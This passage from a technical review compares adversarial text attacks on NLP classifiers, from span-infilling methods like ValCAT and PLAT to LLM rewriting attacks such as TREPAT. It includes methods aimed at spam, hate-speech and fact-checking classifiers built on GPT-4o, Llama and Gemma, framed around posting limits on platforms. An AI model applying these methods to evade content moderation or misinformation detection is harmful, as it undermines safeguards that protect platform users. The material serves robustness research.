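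To calculate the perturbation rate, Deng and colleagues count an insertion as the number of words added. For a replacement, they count the words in the longer span and subtract the number of words that the old and new spans share in the same order. Changing "like molten metal" to "nothing like air" therefore counts as two changed words, because both three-word spans contain "like".

### PLAT: phrases from a syntax tree

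A sliding window can cover words that don't form a phrase, such as "food has really" in "The quality of the food has really plummeted". PLAT instead uses a parser, a program that groups the words of a sentence into phrases and the phrases into larger ones, forming a tree. The candidates for editing are the noun phrases, verb phrases, prepositional phrases and similar units whose part of the tree is at most four levels deep, a limit that keeps most of them short.

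Lei and colleagues score each phrase by replacing it with as many masks as it has tokens and measuring how far the probability of the correct class falls. They found that this worked better than using one mask for the whole phrase. PLAT then takes the phrases in order of importance:

1. Put a single blank in place of the phrase.
2. Sample 5,000 fillings from BART. At each step, BART draws the next token at random from the 50 most probable ones.
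3. Discard fillings more than three tokens longer than the original phrase.
4. Discard fillings that seem more typical of another class, according to language models fine-tuned on each class.
5. Insert the filling that most lowers the probability of the correct class. If the label changes, stop. Otherwise, move to the next phrase that does not overlap one already edited, up to 11 phrases in total.

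BART fills a blank by regenerating the whole sentence, and it sometimes changes words outside the blank. PLAT keeps only the outputs that leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

With a maximum depth of two levels, PLAT succeeded on 27.4% of Yelp reviews, compared with 98.4% at four levels. But the stricter limit also leaves fewer places to edit, so the drop does not show that short phrases are hard to attack. Allowing 25 levels, which almost removes the limit, raised the success rate by 0.3 percentage points and increased the number of edits by about 30%. It also reduced new grammar errors per text from 0.33 to 0.19. Lei and colleagues attribute this drop in errors to longer fillings, which depend less on the surrounding words and cause fewer errors where the new text meets the old.

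Allowing longer fillings had less effect. Raising the limit from three extra tokens to 15 increased the success rate from 98.4% to 99.0% and the number of edits by about 30%.

### What a longer edit can express

These edits all fooled the victim:

| Attack | Original | Edited | Victim's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValCAT | The air tasted like molten metal | The air tasted nothing like air | neutral → contradiction |
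| PLAT | I love this place | I can't recommend Aptopia enough | positive → negative |
| PLAT | The quality of the food has really plummeted | The quality of the food has also somewhat plummeted | negative → positive |
| PLAT | was Al Gore | was his predecessor Senator Al Gore | neutral → contradiction |

PLAT's "can't recommend … enough" is the clearest example of a phrase that single-token edits would struggle to produce. The full phrase is strong praise, but "I can't recommend this place" means the opposite, and an attack that edits one token at a time would have to pass through an incomplete version like that. On the same review, CLARE produced "I hate this place" and TextFooler produced "I aime this place". PLAT's sentence is still positive, although it includes a fictitious restaurant name generated by BART.

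CLARE could produce "nothing like air" in two steps, by inserting "nothing" before "like" and merging "molten metal" into "air". But after the insertion alone, the sentence would mean that the air tasted nothing like molten metal, which contradicts the original. ValCAT has to preserve the meaning only in the finished sentence, which still ends with "the taste of blood". BERT-Attack changed the same sentence to "The air tasted through boiling armor - the taste of betrayal".

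Two ordinary single-word edits could make PLAT's change to the complaint about food, which turns "really" into "also somewhat". CLARE instead changed "plummeted" to "soared", which reverses the complaint, and TextFooler changed it to "engulfed", which makes no sense. PLAT's version weakens the complaint but keeps it. In this case, the benefit comes from which candidates are available and how the attack chooses between them.

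Longer edits also give the model more room to add facts. The Al Gore edit invents a relationship between Gore and someone else. In an item about Jupiter's moon Ganymede, PLAT changed "Jet Propulsion Lab" to "JPL-Caltech STOCKHOLM". A Stockholm dateline suggests world news, and the classifier labeled the item as world news. On AG News, 54% of the phrases that PLAT attacked were noun phrases and another 27% were proper nouns, so its edits often change the names and subjects of a story.

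### Earlier attacks on more than one word

The ValCAT paper calls its method "the first variable-length adversarial attack method against language models" and says it extends the unit of editing from words to spans. Several earlier attacks are relevant to this claim.

*AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) is a black-box attack that adds whole modifiers to a text. It uses grammatical rules to find places that can take an adverb phrase, a prepositional phrase, a clause or an appositive (a noun phrase that renames another). A neural network then generates the modifier. For example, it can expand "most people" to "most people whom I interviewed".

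The network is given the phrase to be expanded and the type of modifier, but not the rest of the text. Shao and colleagues chose this design partly so that one network would work on texts from different datasets. The network turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a modifier, and the attack searches for codes whose modifiers mislead the victim classifier.

In tasks that compare two sentences, AdvExpander adds the same modifier to both if they have the same meaning, to preserve the correct label. In one case, it added "whom I interviewed" to two questions about vehicle accessories, and BERT no longer recognised them as paraphrases.

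AdvExpander cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB from 92.0% to 16.4% and on SNLI from 90.7% to 27.2%. Successful attacks on SNLI lengthened the sentence pairs from an average of 24 words to 37.

VL-Attack, from *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), edits one token at a time. "Variable-length" refers to the length of the whole text, which changes because the attack can insert and delete tokens as well as replace them. It is a white-box attack that uses the victim's gradients to choose its edits.

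VL-Attack also depends on a special blank token. While fine-tuning the victim, Guo and colleagues insert this token at random positions so that the victim learns to treat it as empty space. The attack can then put a blank into a text without disturbing the prediction and use gradients to find the most damaging word for that position. The attack reduced accuracy on IMDB from 90.4% to 3.5% while changing only 1.3% of the tokens. But an attacker would need to influence how the victim is trained, which an ordinary platform user cannot do.

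MAYA (Chen, Su and Wei, 2021, *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning*) came closest to ValCAT's idea. It uses a parser to divide a sentence into constituents, which range from short phrases to the whole sentence, and rewrites each one with paraphrasing models. One model translates the constituent into another language and back, another is based on T5, and a third changes the style.

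MAYA also masks each word in turn. If masking a word affects the victim model more than any paraphrase does, BERT proposes ten replacements for it. MAYA compares the best replacement with the best paraphrase, keeps whichever does more damage, and repeats the process until the predicted label changes.

The paraphrasing models receive a constituent without the sentence around it, so the result may not fit. Lei and colleagues give an example from their tests, in which MAYA edited the complaint about food. After "has really", it replaced "plummeted over the past year" with "last year was a big one for the fall", which is a complete sentence and doesn't fit there.

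MAYA also restricts its paraphrases, so Lei and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that it has no restrictions comparable to PLAT's. It uses an automatic checker to reject paraphrases that add grammar errors, and a sentence encoder to choose the one closest in meaning to the original. These checks evidently miss a lot. In Lei and colleagues' tests, MAYA added 5.23 grammar errors per Yelp review, although Chen and colleagues had found slightly fewer errors than in the originals on their own datasets. The texts in Chen and colleagues' sentiment dataset are much shorter, averaging 21 words compared with 130 on Yelp.

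Several attacks edited more than one word at a time before ValCAT. AdvExpander inserted multi-word modifiers in 2020, and MAYA rewrote whole phrases in 2021. R&R, also from 2021, replaced three words with two, three or four by filling BERT masks. The ValCAT paper's conclusion makes the narrower claim that ValCAT is the first variable-length contextualised attack based on an encoder-decoder model, which fits the evidence better. MAYA had used a T5-based model without the context, while R&R used the context but relied on BERT. PLAT, from the same year as ValCAT, also used an encoder-decoder model with the context.

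### Results against word-level attacks

Deng and colleagues compared ValCAT with BERT-Attack on fine-tuned BERT classifiers, using 1,000 texts from each dataset:

| Dataset (perplexity of originals) | Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (98.4) | ValCAT | 62.6% | 16.1% | 136.2 | 0.922 |
| | BERT-Attack | 49.7% | 17.3% | 326.9 | 0.873 |
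| Yelp (71.1) | ValCAT | 93.1% | 11.6% | 81.6 | 0.950 |
| | BERT-Attack | 79.5% | 14.1% | 162.9 | 0.881 |
| IMDB (58.8) | ValCAT | 86.5% | 6.7% | 65.6 | 0.977 |
| | BERT-Attack | 80.7% | 7.8% | 98.0 | 0.950 |
| MNLI, second sentence (79.5) | ValCAT | 97.0% | 20.4% | 89.5 | 0.869 |
| | BERT-Attack | 78.6% | 18.9% | 146.9 | 0.764 |

ValCAT succeeded more often than BERT-Attack on every dataset, with a lead ranging from 5.8 percentage points on IMDB to 27.0 on the first sentences of SNLI pairs. The two differed most in fluency. The perplexity of ValCAT's Yelp reviews was about 15% higher than that of the originals, while BERT-Attack's was more than twice as high. ValCAT also changed slightly fewer words on the three datasets of single texts, although each of its edits can cover several words.

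BERT-Attack succeeded on 94.7% of Yelp reviews in its own paper but on only 79.5% in the tests by Deng and colleagues, which required a similarity of at least 0.8 on Yelp and allowed changes to at most 40% of the words. These limits applied to both attacks, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it leaves out CLARE. Deng and colleagues treat BERT-Attack as representative of BERT-based attacks, including CLARE. However, CLARE can also insert words, and it had beaten BERT-Attack on every dataset in the CLARE paper.

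Lei and colleagues compared PLAT with CLARE and MAYA. They measured edit distance, the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original text into the edited one, divided by the length of the text.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Edit distance | Perplexity | New grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | PLAT | 98.4% | 0.17 | 56.8 | 0.33 |
| | CLARE | 97.3% | 0.07 | 65.2 | 0.08 |
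| | MAYA | 97.0% | 0.43 | 78.9 | 5.23 |
| AG News | PLAT | 95.7% | 0.34 | 80.3 | 0.58 |
| | CLARE | 68.0% | 0.09 | 97.2 | −0.03 |
| | MAYA | 94.2% | 0.64 | 168.6 | 4.30 |
| MNLI | PLAT | 96.6% | 0.20 | 62.1 | 0.23 |
| | CLARE | 86.2% | 0.10 | 82.7 | 0.09 |
| | MAYA | 92.8% | 0.40 | 104.7 | 2.20 |

PLAT beats CLARE by almost 28 points on AG News, but it makes far more edits. In an item of average length (46 words), PLAT's edit distance of 0.34 means about 16 word edits, while CLARE's 0.09 means about four. On Yelp, where CLARE succeeds on nearly all reviews, PLAT leads by 1.1 points and makes more than twice as many edits.

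Lei and colleagues point out that phrase edits naturally change more words, so the edit distances are not directly comparable. The success rates are not directly comparable either, because CLARE discards candidates whose USE similarity is too low, while PLAT has no similarity threshold. An attack that is allowed to rewrite a third of a news item should succeed more often than one that must stay close to the original. ValCAT, which edits spans but must meet a similarity threshold of 0.8 on AG News, succeeded on only 62.6% of items.

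This objection applies less to the perplexity figures, since more editing would normally make a text less fluent. PLAT had lower perplexity than CLARE on all four datasets in the paper, even though it changed more words, but CLARE introduced fewer grammar errors on all four.

### How much the span itself contributes

Besides the length of its edits, ValCAT differs from BERT-Attack in that it uses T5 instead of BERT, hides the original words and can insert text. To see which parts matter, Deng and colleagues ran restricted versions of ValCAT on Yelp. The word counts in the table are the lengths of the spans that ValCAT replaces. T5's replacements can be up to two words longer.

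| Version | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 79.5% | 14.1% | 162.8 | 449 |
| Replace one word | 87.9% | 12.0% | 84.4 | 340 |
| Replace two words | 86.1% | 13.3% | 81.5 | 325 |
| Replace three words | 80.7% | 16.0% | 77.1 | 266 |
| Replace one or two words | 91.7% | 12.6% | 82.6 | 431 |
| Replace one, two or three words | 90.8% | 13.4% | 81.1 | 490 |
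| Insert only | 86.4% | 14.4% | 86.9 | 799 |
| Full ValCAT | 93.1% | 11.6% | 81.6 | 673 |

On Yelp, ValCAT achieves almost all of its improvement in fluency even when it replaces only single words. Perplexity falls from 162.8 to 84.4, and the full attack, which also replaces longer spans, lowers it by less than three more points.

The one-word version's success rate is 8.4 points higher than BERT-Attack's. Adding two-word spans raises it another 3.8 points, adding three-word spans lowers it by 0.9, and adding Insert raises it by 2.3. Deng and colleagues suggest that three-word replacements do worse on their own because they reach the limit on changes sooner.

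The 8.4-point gain and the drop in perplexity have several possible causes. T5 can write up to three words even when it replaces only one, so the improvement may come from longer output. T5 may also propose better replacements than BERT, or the difference may come from how the two attacks rank and filter candidates. Running ValCAT with T5 limited to one-word replacements could help separate these causes, but the paper does not include this test.

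Changing only the model that proposes replacements can affect the results. When Deng and colleagues replaced the standard T5 with a revised version of about the same size, perplexity rose from 81.6 to 101.8. Across four models of the T5 family, the success rate varied from 90.3% to 94.2%, a range of 3.9 points, which is about as much as ValCAT gained from adding two-word spans.

ValCAT keeps its advantage under tighter limits on how much it can change the text. On Yelp, Deng and colleagues lowered the maximum share of words changed from 60% to 25% in steps, while raising the minimum similarity from 0.6 to 0.95. ValCAT's success rate fell more slowly than those of the three word-level attacks in the comparison and was still almost 70% under the strictest limits. The test did not include the one-word version of ValCAT, so it supports the attack as a whole but does not show that replacing spans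 caused the advantage.

In PLAT's own test, replacing phrase edits with TextFooler's word replacements gave a broadly similar result. On Yelp, the success rate fell from 98.4% to 97.7%, or about six reviews out of the 1,000 tested. The edit distance fell from 0.17 to 0.09, so word edits were nearly as successful with about half the changes. However, the text was less fluent, with the higher perplexity already mentioned and a doubling of new grammar errors from 0.33 to 0.68.

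The fluency gap may be due more to the switch from BART to a word embedding than to the length of the edits. Replacing BART with another infilling model made little difference. T5 and a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to fill blanks both gave a perplexity of 61.4, compared with 56.8 for BART, and their success rates were within 0.3 points of BART's. Yelp is also poorly suited to showing a difference in success rates, because nearly every attack in the comparison succeeds there. Lei and colleagues did not run the test on AG News, where PLAT's lead over CLARE was largest.

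Chen and colleagues compared words and phrases more directly, though with paraphrases instead of infilling. On SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews, MAYA succeeded on 51.9% of texts when it could edit only phrases. BERT-Attack, which edits only words, succeeded on 90.4%, and the full MAYA, which edits both, on 98.8%. Phrase edits alone were therefore much weaker than word edits, but combining the two added 8.4 points over word edits alone. Some of that gain may come from MAYA's search, which rescores all options after every edit.

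AdvExpander provides the best evidence that longer edits can fool a classifier on texts where word replacements fail. Shao and colleagues combined pairs of attacks and counted a pair as successful on a text if either attack fooled the classifier. On a dataset of paired questions from Quora, BERT-Attack alone reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 36.6%. Adding TextFooler, another word-level attack, lowered this to 32.8%, while adding AdvExpander lowered it to 22.7%. AdvExpander was the weakest of the three alone, leaving accuracy at 44.2%, so it helps by succeeding on different texts. But it only inserts words, so the benefit may come from insertion in general rather than from longer edits. BAE's single-word insertions also succeeded on many texts where its replacements failed.

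On Yelp, extending the replaced span from one word to two or three raised the attack success rate by only a few percentage points. The tests do not establish how much attacks using T5 and BART gain from longer replacements, or whether replacing spans helps more on news topics than on reviews.

### The cost of larger candidates

ValCAT needed 673 queries per Yelp review, compared with 449 for BERT-Attack. Many of ValCAT's queries are used to rank spans, with one query for each span of one to three words. A text of *n* words has *n* one-word spans, *n* − 1 two-word spans and *n* − 2 three-word spans, or 3*n* − 3 in total. A 100-word review therefore takes 297 queries before the first edit, about three times as many as ranking single words. At 100 posts a day, 673 queries would take about a week.

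Insertion uses the most queries, 799 when used alone. The version that replaces only single words needs 340, which is fewer than BERT-Attack, and it still succeeds more often than BERT-Attack does. An attacker with a limited number of queries would probably prefer it to the full ValCAT. Computation is a smaller problem, since ValCAT took an average of 34 seconds to produce a successful adversarial text on a data-centre graphics card.

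PLAT took about 96 seconds per successful attack on a Yelp review, using an older consumer graphics card. Lei and colleagues do not report how many queries it makes, but the number is probably very large, because PLAT samples 5,000 fillings for each phrase and has to query the victim model about each distinct one that passes its filters. Even if only a tenth were distinct and passed, a single phrase would require 500 queries.

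Lei and colleagues tested how many samples PLAT needs on Yelp:

| Samples per phrase | Success rate | Edit distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.8% | 0.28 | 55.7 |
| 50 | 83.7% | 0.30 | 53.6 |
| 100 | 92.2% | 0.28 | 54.0 |
| 500 | 97.6% | 0.22 | 56.0 |
| 5,000 | 98.4% | 0.17 | 56.8 |
| 10,000 | 98.5% | 0.16 | 57.3 |

PLAT succeeded less often than CLARE (83.7% against 97.3%) when it drew 50 samples per phrase, the number of candidates that BAE takes for each word. Drawing more than 500 samples hardly raised the success rate but reduced the number of edits, presumably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a filling that changes the label by itself. Fluency barely changed. Random samples from BART are nearly always readable, but few of them mislead the victim classifier.

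Chen and colleagues trained a second BERT model to predict which edit MAYA would choose. They trained it against their own copy of the victim model, so the real attack could skip most of the queries. On SST-2, this cut the average number of queries from 71 to 18, and the success rate fell from 98.8% to 94.4%. On AG News, the average fell from 203 to 42, but the success rate dropped more, from 93.1% to 81.0%.

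The copy can have a different design from the victim. When Chen and colleagues attacked RoBERTa on SST-2, a model trained against BERT succeeded on 94.9% of texts, compared with 95.2% for one trained against RoBERTa itself. At around 20 queries per text, such an attack would fit within a platform's limit of 100 posts a day. Neither ValCAT nor PLAT includes anything similar, although both could in principle use such a model to choose among their candidates.

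### Span edits in 2025 and 2026

Some newer attacks have returned to replacing one word with another. Singh and colleagues compare their genetic algorithm, GAversary, with BAE and another word-level attack, but not with ValCAT or PLAT. Their examples show familiar faults in the older methods: BAE replaced "powerful" with "short" in a film review, and the other attack changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news item.

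Other attacks rewrite whole sentences. *destroR*, the Bangla benchmark, combines word swaps with paraphrasing and back-translation. None of its methods edits only a phrase within a sentence. The paper describes TextFooler and BAE as the standard black-box baselines.

*Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (2025) criticises word-level and local edits for ignoring the broader context, which can make the changes inconsistent with the rest of the text. Its method uses pretrained language models to refine an edited text repeatedly, with an objective that rewards both a wrong label and natural language. The criticism partly applies to ValCAT and PLAT. T5 and BART read the surrounding text, but both attacks fill one blank at a time and never revise an earlier edit. For example, if PLAT renames a restaurant in the first sentence of a review, its procedure does not ensure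 that the last sentence uses the new name.

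## Proposing edits with a language model that reads the original text

ValCAT can replace a span with one of a different length, but its infilling model is "blind to the information of the target span", as Deng and colleagues put it. Only a later similarity filter therefore keeps the replacement close to the original meaning. BERT-Attack lets its model use the original word but can only replace tokens one for one.

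An instruction-following language model, the kind behind chatbots, has neither restriction. It receives the original text *x* together with a request, such as to make the text less formal without changing its meaning. It then draws a complete rewrite *x′* from

*p*(*x′* | instruction, *x*).

Every new word can depend on the original words, and the rewrite can be any length. A model that is given "The food was good" and instructed to keep its meaning is unlikely to produce "not worth the money", as an infilling model might. However, the instruction does not specify which wording will fool the classifier, so most attacks also search for one that does.

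### Paraphrasing first, then editing words

Madrueño, Fernández-Isabel and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing text adversarial example generation using large language models*, present an attack that assumes soft-label access. It first prompts a language model to paraphrase the whole text. It then uses other prompts to change the words that most affect the victim's prediction, by replacing a word with a synonym, misspelling it, or inserting a neutral word beside it.

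The experiments used two sentiment tasks, one with single-sentence reviews and one with full-length reviews. The attack deceived the victim classifiers 29–85% more than the best existing methods in the comparison and preserved meaning about as well. Some of this gain may come from its misspellings, which BERT-Attack and CLARE do not use.

### TREPAT: splitting a rewrite into small edits

TREPAT, which Przybyła and colleagues presented at a conference in November 2025, uses rewrites as a source of span edits. It also needs soft-label access, and works as follows:

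1. Split the text into fragments at line breaks and sentence ends. Split long sentences further at dashes, quotation marks, commas and colons, as long as each piece has at least 60 characters.
2. Ask a language model for five rewordings of each fragment.
3. Compare each rewording with the original fragment and list the differences. Each difference replaces one run of words with another.
4. Discard differences that only add or only delete words, and those that alter more than two thirds of the fragment or a third of the whole text.
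5. Apply the remaining edits by beam search, keeping the five versions that most lower the probability of the original class. Stop when the label changes. If the edits run out, request new rewordings of the best version so far.

In one example, the model turned "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". TREPAT extracts three edits from this:

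| Original words | New words |
|---|---|
| rise of | surge in |
| is resulting in | has caused |
| discontent | unease |

The search can apply the edits in any combination, which gives seven possible versions of the sentence. An attack that edits one token at a time would have difficulty making the second edit, because it would first have to produce an ungrammatical phrase like "has resulting in".

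TREPAT gives its language model only one fragment at a time. Przybyła and colleagues chose this because language models, especially small ones, often left out parts of long sentences. But it can cause errors. In a sentence saying the *Guardian* "quickly – and very quietly – rowed back" a claim, TREPAT replaced "rowed back" with "it revised", which gave the sentence two subjects. The model had presumably received only the words after the dash and added the missing subject. BERT-Attack did worse on the same sentence, changing the newspaper's name to "forward".

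Six language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters scored similarly, and the smallest did best on news articles. The most effective instructions asked for a style unlike the source's, with informal language for news and encyclopaedia text and formal language for social media posts.

### Rewriting and masked models under a query limit

Przybyła and colleagues compared TREPAT with BERT-Attack and an early version of BeamAttack on four misinformation tasks. They allowed 50 queries per text, which is within their estimate of how many posts a platform accepts in a day. The table gives the share of texts on which each attack changed a BERT classifier's decision, with the average similarity between the successful altered texts and their originals in brackets. Similarity was measured with BLEURT, a neural model that compares meaning.

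| Attack | Propaganda (24 words) | Fact-checking (41 words) | Rumours (320 words) | Biased news (709 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 34.6% (0.72) | 30.9% (0.76) | 5.3% (0.53) | 0% |
| BERT-Attack, random word order | 34.6% (0.71) | 16.8% (0.75) | 6.3% (0.48) | 11.0% (0.67) |
| BeamAttack | 24.0% (0.78) | 10.1% (0.90) | 3.6% (0.88) | 0% |
| TREPAT | 38.7% (0.71) | 44.4% (0.82) | 14.2% (0.87) | 18.5% (0.94) |
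| TREPAT, whole rewordings | 56.3% (0.54) | 64.4% (0.73) | 17.1% (0.69) | 30.0% (0.90) |

On short propaganda texts, TREPAT was only slightly ahead of BERT-Attack, though it made fewer queries (28 compared with 40). Its lead was larger on fact-checking, where it made 34 queries and BERT-Attack made 47.

BERT-Attack uses one query per word to rank the words in a text, so on an article of 709 words it reaches its query limit before it makes an edit. Its zeros for biased news therefore don't show that BERT proposes useless words. When Przybyła and colleagues skipped the ranking and took words in random order, the attack succeeded on 11.0% of articles. TREPAT still did better, and its texts were much closer to the originals.

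BeamAttack also depends on making many queries. Averaged over all tasks and victim classifiers, both versions of TREPAT led at limits of 10 to 100 queries, and BeamAttack led only at 250. Przybyła and colleagues used small search settings for BeamAttack and expect further tuning to improve it.

The comparison leaves out CLARE, which would have made little progress within 50 queries. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) reports that CLARE's successful attacks on IMDB reviews took an average of 29,460 queries against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. An attacker making 100 posts a day would need almost ten months to make that many queries for one review.

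Submitting each rewording whole instead of splitting it fooled the classifier more often on every task (last row of the table), but on propaganda the similarity to the original fell from 0.71 to 0.54.

Two linguists also compared TREPAT's successful texts with those of the strongest competing attack for each task and victim classifier. Where they had a preference, they judged that TREPAT preserved meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. The results were closer for how natural the language sounded, and on fact-checking they preferred the competitor 60% of the time. In one pair, BERT-Attack changed a mythical horse's "eight legs" to "six legs", while TREPAT wrote "eight hooves!", which is odd but keeps the number.

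Word replacement sometimes works better than rewriting. In the Bangla tests of *destroR*, BAE fooled classifiers already trained on adversarial examples on 54.2% of the texts, while a paraphrase attack fooled them on only 15.3%. The paraphrase attack used a version of T5 rather than an instruction-following model, and it tried only one paraphrase per text, whereas BAE could search through many replacements.

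### Large language models as victims

Masked-model substitutions still fool classifiers built on large language models. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion had already found that larger classifiers can be easier to fool than BERT when there is no query limit. The TREPAT experiments include classifiers fine-tuned from Google's Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, under the same limit of 50 queries. For biased news, the table uses the version of BERT-Attack with random word order.

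| Task | Attack | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | BERT-Attack | 34.6% | 40.9% | 36.3% |
| | TREPAT | 38.7% | 49.3% | 39.2% |
| Fact-checking | BERT-Attack | 30.9% | 31.9% | 33.1% |
| | TREPAT | 44.4% | 33.3% | 34.1% |
| Rumours | BERT-Attack | 5.3% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | TREPAT | 14.2% | 17.8% | 18.3% |
| Biased news | BERT-Attack | 11.0% | 27.8% | 20.0% |
| | TREPAT | 18.5% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

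BERT-Attack succeeded more often against both Gemma classifiers than against BERT on all four tasks. TREPAT's lead on fact-checking shrank from 13.5 percentage points against BERT to about one against Gemma. On the long biased-news articles, BERT-Attack overtook TREPAT, but TREPAT's edits stayed much more similar to the originals (0.94 compared with about 0.67). Rewriting therefore has a smaller advantage over masked-model substitution against the Gemma classifiers.

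A large language model can also classify texts from a written description of the task, without fine-tuning. There is less evidence about word-replacement attacks on such classifiers. *LBA* (2026), a hard-label attack that replaces words under a tight query limit, fooled LLaMA-7b-chat by changing "notch" to "buttocks" and "prompt" to "expeditious". The paper presents the altered text as more fluent than the output of other hard-label attacks.

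In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, used as classifiers for spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Their attack needs only hard labels. One language model explains the victim's decision, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores the rewrite for similarity. These steps repeat for up to eight rounds. The attack succeeded on 47% to 97% of texts against GPT-4o and 61% to 100% against Llama. PromptAttack, an earlier attack that asks a language model for fixed kinds of edits such as typos, synonyms and paraphrases, succeeded on at most 1.2%.

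But many of the successful rewrites had lost what made the original harmful. Sultana and colleagues found that hateful and toxic messages became less aggressive, and that spam often lost its links and phone numbers. A classifier is right to accept a message that is no longer hateful. This problem is likely to matter most for hate speech, where the attack succeeded on 97% of texts against GPT-4o and 99% against Llama.

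### Rewriting against fact-checking systems

Some fact-checking systems search for evidence before they judge a claim, and return only "true" or "false". Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, attacked four of them with ten queries per claim. Their attack uses GPT-4o twice, once to rewrite the claim and once to revise the instructions after each failure. Against the three systems based on recent language models, it succeeded on 20.0% to 40.3% of claims, while CLARE succeeded on 0.5% to 3.9%. (Bethany and Chiang (2025), in *CAMOUFLAGE*, had reported the same experiments a year earlier.)

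The comparison gives the rewriting attack an advantage over CLARE. CLARE needs class probabilities, which the target systems do not provide, so Bethany and colleagues ran it against a substitute RoBERTa classifier. CLARE's edits therefore had to fool a system they were not designed for, while the rewriting attack could learn from the target system itself. The team argues that access to the target system explains little of the gap, because their attack still succeeded on 14.6% to 35.9% of claims when they left the instructions unchanged. But that version also submitted up to ten rewrites to the target system, so it had the same advantage.

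The fourth system, ClaimBuster, is older and matches claims by their wording. Rewriting succeeded against it on 97.0% of claims, compared with 26.6% for CLARE. However, ClaimBuster often answered that it had too little information about a reworded claim, which the team counted as a wrong answer.

### Harder to bound, and more expensive

An attack that replaces words can limit how many it changes, and a reader can check each replacement. A free rewrite has no separate replacements to count or check. In the fact-checking experiments, the original claims averaged 103 characters, and the successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer. Turning an original into its rewrite took about 70 to 86 single-character edits. A perturbation rate for such a text would show little more than that most of it had changed.

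These attacks therefore rely on automatic judgements of meaning, which can miss important changes. Bethany and colleagues accept a rewrite only if two similarity scores pass their thresholds and GPT-4o confirms that the central claim is the same. The successful rewrites still used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the originals, which the team treats as a change of style. But "The bridge might be unsafe" can be true when "The bridge is unsafe" is false, so a system that answers "true" to the hedged version may be right. Sultana and colleagues found that Llama gave high similarity scores even to rewrites that kept only fragments of the original message.

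The rewriting model may also avoid content that the attacker wants to keep. Przybyła and colleagues report that language models often replaced sensitive or crude language with euphemisms that did not fit the text. BERT is not trained to avoid such language and proposes words that are probable in the context.

TREPAT avoids part of the counting problem by breaking each rewrite into separate replacements and limiting their size. But it has no similarity threshold, so it depends on the language model following the instruction to keep the meaning.

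Each proposal also takes more time and money. BERT-Attack took 16 seconds for a whole film review, while the fact-checking attack takes 45 to 90 seconds and costs $0.30 to $0.50 for a claim of one or two sentences. Sultana and colleagues paid about $0.07 per text with GPT-4o, and $0.015 for a simpler version that uses one model to explain, instruct and rewrite. An attacker who can submit only ten posts a day may accept the extra time and expense, since CLARE would need thousands of queries for the same text.

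## Similarity and fluency filters, and how far they set the success rate

The filters on meaning and fluency can affect an attack's success rate as much as its method of finding edits does. On AG News, removing one of CLARE's two filters raised its success rate by 16.6 percentage points, slightly more than its lead over BERT-Attack.

### Similarity of a whole text or of a window

USE similarity is the most common filter on meaning. Changing one word usually moves the vector of a long review less than that of a short sentence, so a threshold that rejects replacing "good" with "bad" in "The food was good" might accept the same swap in a 200-word review.

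CLARE and TextFooler reduce this problem by encoding only a window of 15 words around the edit, so an edit has similar weight in long and short texts. But the score doesn't reflect anything outside the window, including any later sentence that the edit contradicts.

Small changes can also add up when a filter compares each candidate with the partly edited text instead of the source text. Jin and colleagues describe TextFooler's filter as a comparison with the source text, but their pseudocode compares each candidate with the text just before the current edit. The version of TextFooler in the software library TextAttack also uses the text just before the current edit.

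According to a comment in the library's code, the original program also contains an error. Angular similarity is

1 − θ/π,

where θ is the angle between two vectors in radians. TextFooler's code leaves out the division by π and requires 1 − θ to be at least 0.5. The angle can therefore be at most 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), which is a true angular similarity of 0.841 and a cosine of 0.878. With the correct formula, a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed any angle up to 90 degrees.

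The filter is thus much stricter than its stated threshold suggests, but only for one edit at a time. If two edits in the same window each turn its vector by 0.5 radians in the same direction, the cosine with the original window falls to 0.54. A third such edit lowers it to 0.07. This may help explain why TextFooler's AG News texts had an average similarity of only 0.57 to their originals.

Jin and colleagues also ran TextFooler without the similarity filter. The success rates below follow from their accuracy figures for a BERT classifier:

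| Dataset (average length) | Success with filter | Success without | Similarity with filter | Similarity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (20 words) | 86.6% | 92.8% | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| IMDB (215 words) | 85.0% | 87.7% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| SNLI (8 words) | 95.5% | 96.0% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| MNLI (11 words) | 88.7% | 90.7% | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The filter made little difference on the short sentences of SNLI and MNLI. Jin and colleagues say this is because the encoder is less sensitive to changes in meaning in texts of under 20 tokens. TextAttack's version skips the filter for any text shorter than the window. If the original program did too, most of these sentences were never filtered, which may be a simpler explanation.

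Across the datasets and victim models that Jin and colleagues tested, average similarity fell almost linearly as the share of words changed rose, with an r² of 0.94 for classification and 0.97 for sentence pairs. They conclude that both are useful measures of how much a text has changed. But if the two agree so closely, the similarity score adds little to a count of edits, and a one-word substitution that reverses the meaning scores well on both.

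### Parts of speech, grammar and the number of edits

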